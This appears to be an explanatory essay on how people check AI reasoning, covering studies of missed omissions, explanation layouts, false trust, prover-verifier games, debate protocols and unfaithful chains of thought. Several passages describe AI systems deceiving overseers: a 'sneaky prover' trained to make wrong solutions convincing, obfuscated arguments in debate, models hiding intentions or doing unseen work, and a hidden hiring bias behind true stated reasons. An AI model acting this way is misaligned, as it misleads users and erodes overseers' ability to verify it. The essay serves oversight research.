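Ought examined nine false claims that passed under the ordinary rule. In eight of them, judges had failed to notice that key evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims described the film's politics, its controversial reception and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading. None of them showed that the reviewer was excited because of the politics, and in fact the reviewer admired the film's artistic treatment of history.

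An omission like this is easier to miss in an argument than in a Sudoku row, because everyone knows which nine digits the row should contain, but there is no such list for an argument.

### What readers notice

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, also found that readers tend to miss omissions. They showed each of 800 people one piece of AI reasoning about whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction or invented a detail.

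| Reasoning shown | Readers who reported an error | Average trust, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |

Since 15.5% of readers reported an error even when the reasoning was sound, some of the 39.4% who reported one when a step was missing were probably guessing or objecting to something else. Omissions were also the most common kind of error in the ordinary reasoning of the six models Park and colleagues examined. AI models asked to find the same errors missed omissions much more often than contradictions or invented details.

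In Park and colleagues' study, people's trust in the system correlated strongly with whether they agreed with its verdict (0.82), but average trust also fell by about a point when the reasoning contradicted itself. Their conclusion that trust depends on agreement "regardless" of flaws in the reasoning is therefore too strong. Readers responded mainly to flaws that were easy to see. Compared with a neutral tone, a confident tone cut the odds that they reported an error by about 39%, but hardly affected how much they trusted the system.

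Layout can make errors easier to find. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 university students ten solutions to primary school maths problems, each four to seven steps long. One solution was correct, and each of the other nine contained a planted error. The students had to judge whether each solution was correct and name the wrong step if there was one.

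| Layout | Right verdicts | Wrong step located | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| One step at a time, with coloured numbers | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Lines of simple code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Diagram linking the steps | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

A student who called every solution wrong would have got 90% of the verdicts right, more than any group achieved, so locating the error is the better measure. Students did best on it with the diagram. Like Fang and colleagues' graphs, the diagram showed which results each step used, so students didn't have to work that out from the text. The differences in time could be due to chance. The paper gives the same test statistic for verdicts, error locations and times, which is almost certainly a copying mistake. However, separate comparisons between pairs of layouts also favour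 the interactive ones.

These results are encouraging for short arithmetic problems. Even with plain text, students located about two-thirds of the errors in roughly a minute per solution. But every group saw the steps, so the experiment can't show whether seeing them helps people catch more errors than seeing only the answer.

### Better judgement or more trust?

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) did make that comparison in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They recruited people who had finished secondary school and gave them questions from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each participant judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for correct judgments. There were five groups of 25, and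 each group saw a different kind of explanation.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer, written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against, written afterwards | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the full reasoning accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones, so their judgement improved slightly. This doesn't support the paper's claim that reasoning, like one-sided arguments, makes people accept more answers whether or not they are correct. The researchers recommend giving arguments for and against, but chance could easily produce the seven-point drop in wrong answers accepted, because each percentage rests on only about 100 judgements.

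People in every group accepted about half of the wrong answers, whatever they were shown, and this result is harder to dismiss. Seeing the steps is of limited use to readers who can't judge whether those steps are correct.

Feeling that the reasoning made sense was also a poor guide to whether the answer was right. When people said that the full reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, but only 55.8% of their verdicts were right. When they said it had not helped, they accepted 35.6% of answers and 66.7% of their verdicts were right. Confusing reasoning was often a sign of a wrong answer, and readers judged answers more accurately when they treated confusion as a reason for doubt.

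### Training models to write checkable solutions

Developers can train a model to write clearer solutions, but ordinary training can make its solutions harder to read. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for right answers to primary school maths problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unreadable.

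They then set up a game played in rounds. In each round, they first trained a small model, the verifier, to tell right solutions from wrong ones, and then trained a much larger model, the prover, in two roles. The helpful prover earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the sneaky prover for incorrect ones that did. The next verifier trained on these solutions, so it had to learn to catch subtler mistakes.

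In one late sneaky solution, two flatmates paint 1,150 square feet. A gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The solution gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25, rounds up to four gallons and gets $100 per person. The division should give 2.875, but the later steps follow correctly from the wrong figure. Three gallons are enough, so each person owes $75.

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether solutions that were clearer to a small model were also clearer to people. They had 75 contractors judge solutions from the helpful prover and from the model trained only on answers, with 45 seconds for each solution and no calculator or scratch paper. Across nearly 16,000 judgements, the contractors became slower and less accurate as the answer-only training went on, but faster and more accurate as training with the game went on. By the end, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as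 those the model wrote before training, and far more of them were correct.

The helpful prover still solved fewer problems than the model trained only on answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax, but think their experiment may overstate it because the same text had to serve as both the model's reasoning and its explanation. They suggest letting one model reason in any form and training another to turn the result into a readable solution.

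The sneaky role also carries a risk, because training that makes honest solutions convincing can make dishonest ones convincing too. In a pilot, ten contractors found the sneaky prover's mistakes harder to spot in solutions from later rounds of training. Fatigue may have contributed, since they saw the rounds in order over a month. The researchers could tell honest and dishonest solutions apart during training only because they had an answer key.

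### Steps that did not produce the answer

One objection to step checking is that the steps a model shows may not be how it reached its answer. This is clearest when the model writes its explanation separately. For example, it could fill in a Sudoku by trial and error, then print a line for each row confirming that the row contains every digit. Those lines would all be true without describing how the model found the grid.

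Kim and colleagues' chess experiment showed a related mismatch, in which a model trained only on the final move often did not choose the move it had rated highest. Palod and colleagues cite 2025 work by Chen and others in which reasoning models did not always follow what they wrote. They also cite experiments, some by their own group, in which models reached correct answers through intermediate text that made no sense to a reader.

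Users often don't see the original reasoning. According to Palod and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show summaries instead. People are also poor at distinguishing a model's actual reasoning from an explanation written afterwards. In the exam study, a different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the one-sided arguments after DeepSeek-R1 had answered. Yet participants rated these arguments the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, with 83.0% of responses favourable, compared with 56.5% for DeepSeek-R1's actual reasoning.

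An argument can be sound even if its author reached the conclusion another way. Mathematicians often guess a result from examples, then publish a proof without mentioning the examples. Barnes and Christiano likewise point out in *Debate update* that an honest expert may have relied on intuition, and has to replace it with an argument a layperson can follow.

### Mistakes that nobody can locate

Barnes and Christiano were studying debate, a proposed form of scalable oversight in which two AI systems defend different answers in front of a human judge. The systems split their claims into smaller ones and follow one disputed claim until it is simple enough for the judge to decide. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dispute over a large software change, which might come down to which version of a code library the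 company uses. The judge can settle that without understanding the rest of the code.

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported on trials in which people debated questions, many of them about physics. Some dishonest debaters made claims that were each true but misleading in combination. The researchers fixed this by letting the debaters argue separately about whether the claims supported the answer. The judge could then examine how the claims fit together as its own step, as in Ought's trial.

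They had no fix for what they call obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments that both debaters know contain a mistake, but neither can find it. A dishonest debater could, for example, claim that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes, is itself prime. A quick test proves that it is not, but finding its factors is far harder. The dishonest debater can divide the possible factors into ranges and claim that each range contains none. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't say which without factoring the number.

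Spot checks are even less useful here than on a large Sudoku grid, because RSA-2048 has more than 10³⁰⁰ possible factors to rule out.

A judge who is slightly unsure of every step can't easily tell such an argument from a long, correct one. Ought's *Checking reasoning steps*, a programming tutorial, has a language model judge four correct steps about sharing 96 cookies among 16 people. The model gives them probabilities of 76%, 57%, 51% and 83%, each assuming that the earlier steps are right. Multiplying these gives the solution only an 18% chance of being right, although it is correct. Even a judge who is 99% sure of each step would be only 74% sure of a correct 30-step argument. Barnes and Christiano's honest arguments had around 30 steps when only partly expanded.

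This problem is consistent with the first premise, that correct steps add up to a correct whole. One of the steps is wrong, and a judge who checked every step accurately would find it. But there are too many steps to check, and the debaters can't direct the judge to the wrong one.

### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by no longer requiring the honest debater to locate the mistake. In their protocol, prover-estimator debate, one system (the prover) splits a claim into subclaims, and the other (the estimator) estimates how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim and labels its estimate too high, too low or about right. They repeat this on smaller and smaller claims, and a person judges the last one. The prover receives a larger reward for exposing larger errors in the estimates.

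Suppose the prover makes ten subclaims and both systems know that exactly one is false, but neither knows which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true while giving no chance that all ten are true. If the prover picks one, it will probably be true, so the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. The prover can't gain much without finding the false subclaim.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can hold its own against a dishonest prover in this way, on average, without needing vastly more computing power. An honest prover can also win, but only with a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't depend too heavily on small doubts about its parts. They define this with a number, ρ:

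```
chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε
```

Here ε is the largest chance that any one subclaim is wrong, and the inequality must hold however the errors are related. An argument with a smaller ρ is more stable. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies support it has a ρ of 4. Losing that majority could be certain only if each supporting study had at least a one in four chance of being wrong.

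Step-by-step reasoning is usually much less stable, because one wrong step can ruin it. If a conclusion needs all ten subclaims to be true, and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion can fail up to 10% of the time, so its ρ is 10, the same as the number of subclaims. A Sudoku grid has to pass all 28 checks, so its ρ is 28. Brown-Cohen and colleagues promise a large reduction in checking only when ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims. Their protocol therefore helps most with conclusions that rest on many overlapping pieces of evidence, and least with long chains of deduction.

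The protocol rejects correct arguments that are too unstable, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. An early version of the main theorem also contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of the co-authors found and fixed. The guarantees assume that training leads both systems to play the game well, but the mathematics can't ensure this for real language models.

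### The thinking between the steps

Even if people judge every printed step correctly, most of a model's reasoning can go unsupervised, because the model may do much of its work before it prints a step. If a model works out of sight for an hour and then prints one sentence, a supervisor who grades that sentence is grading only the outcome of the hour's work.

This matters because training rewards any thinking that leads to approved steps, which could include working out what the supervisor is likely to miss. The experiments with readers suggest that such a model might learn to leave out the weak step and sound confident. Kirchner and colleagues warn that training a model's chain of thought to look good could make the model more likely to hide its intentions.

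Ought proposes limiting how much computation happens between readable steps and how much unreadable information passes from one step to the next. This gives a model less opportunity to develop a plan its supervisors can't follow. But hidden work may be useful. Kirchner and colleagues' most accurate model wrote solutions that people could hardly read.

Approving steps in advance offers some protection even without such limits. A business adviser, like the hypothetical assistant described by Uesato's group, gains nothing when a harmful plan raises profits if its training ignores what happens after the supervisor approves the plan. The adviser can still gain from making a bad proposal look good, and this kind of training doesn't guarantee that it will behave well when nobody is checking.

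### Judging an answer and judging a system

How much these objections matter depends on whether someone wants to rely on one answer or on the system that produced it. The argument's fourth premise is that the steps shown are the ones the answer rests on, and "rests on" means something different in each case.

To rely on an answer, a reader needs steps that support it. A Sudoku grid that passes all 28 checks is correct whether the model deduced it, guessed it or copied it. A complete proof can also be checked without knowing how the model found it. Kirchner and colleagues define legibility as the ability to check a solution while "ignoring how the prover reasoned about it".

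Sometimes the steps are reports of things the reader can't see. Suppose a model reviewing research on iron supplements writes that it read forty studies and left out the biased ones. The conclusion depends on whether it did so and whether bias was the real reason for leaving those studies out, so the fourth premise matters here even for a single answer.

To rely on a system, a person needs to know what produces its answers. Suppose a model recommends one job applicant over another and cites her longer experience, but it chose her because of the other applicant's foreign-sounding name. Every stated reason may be true, and she may be the better candidate. Someone who checks the reasons will approve the recommendation and learn nothing about how the model will treat the next applicant. Reading the steps more carefully would not reveal the bias, but changing the name and asking the model again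 might.
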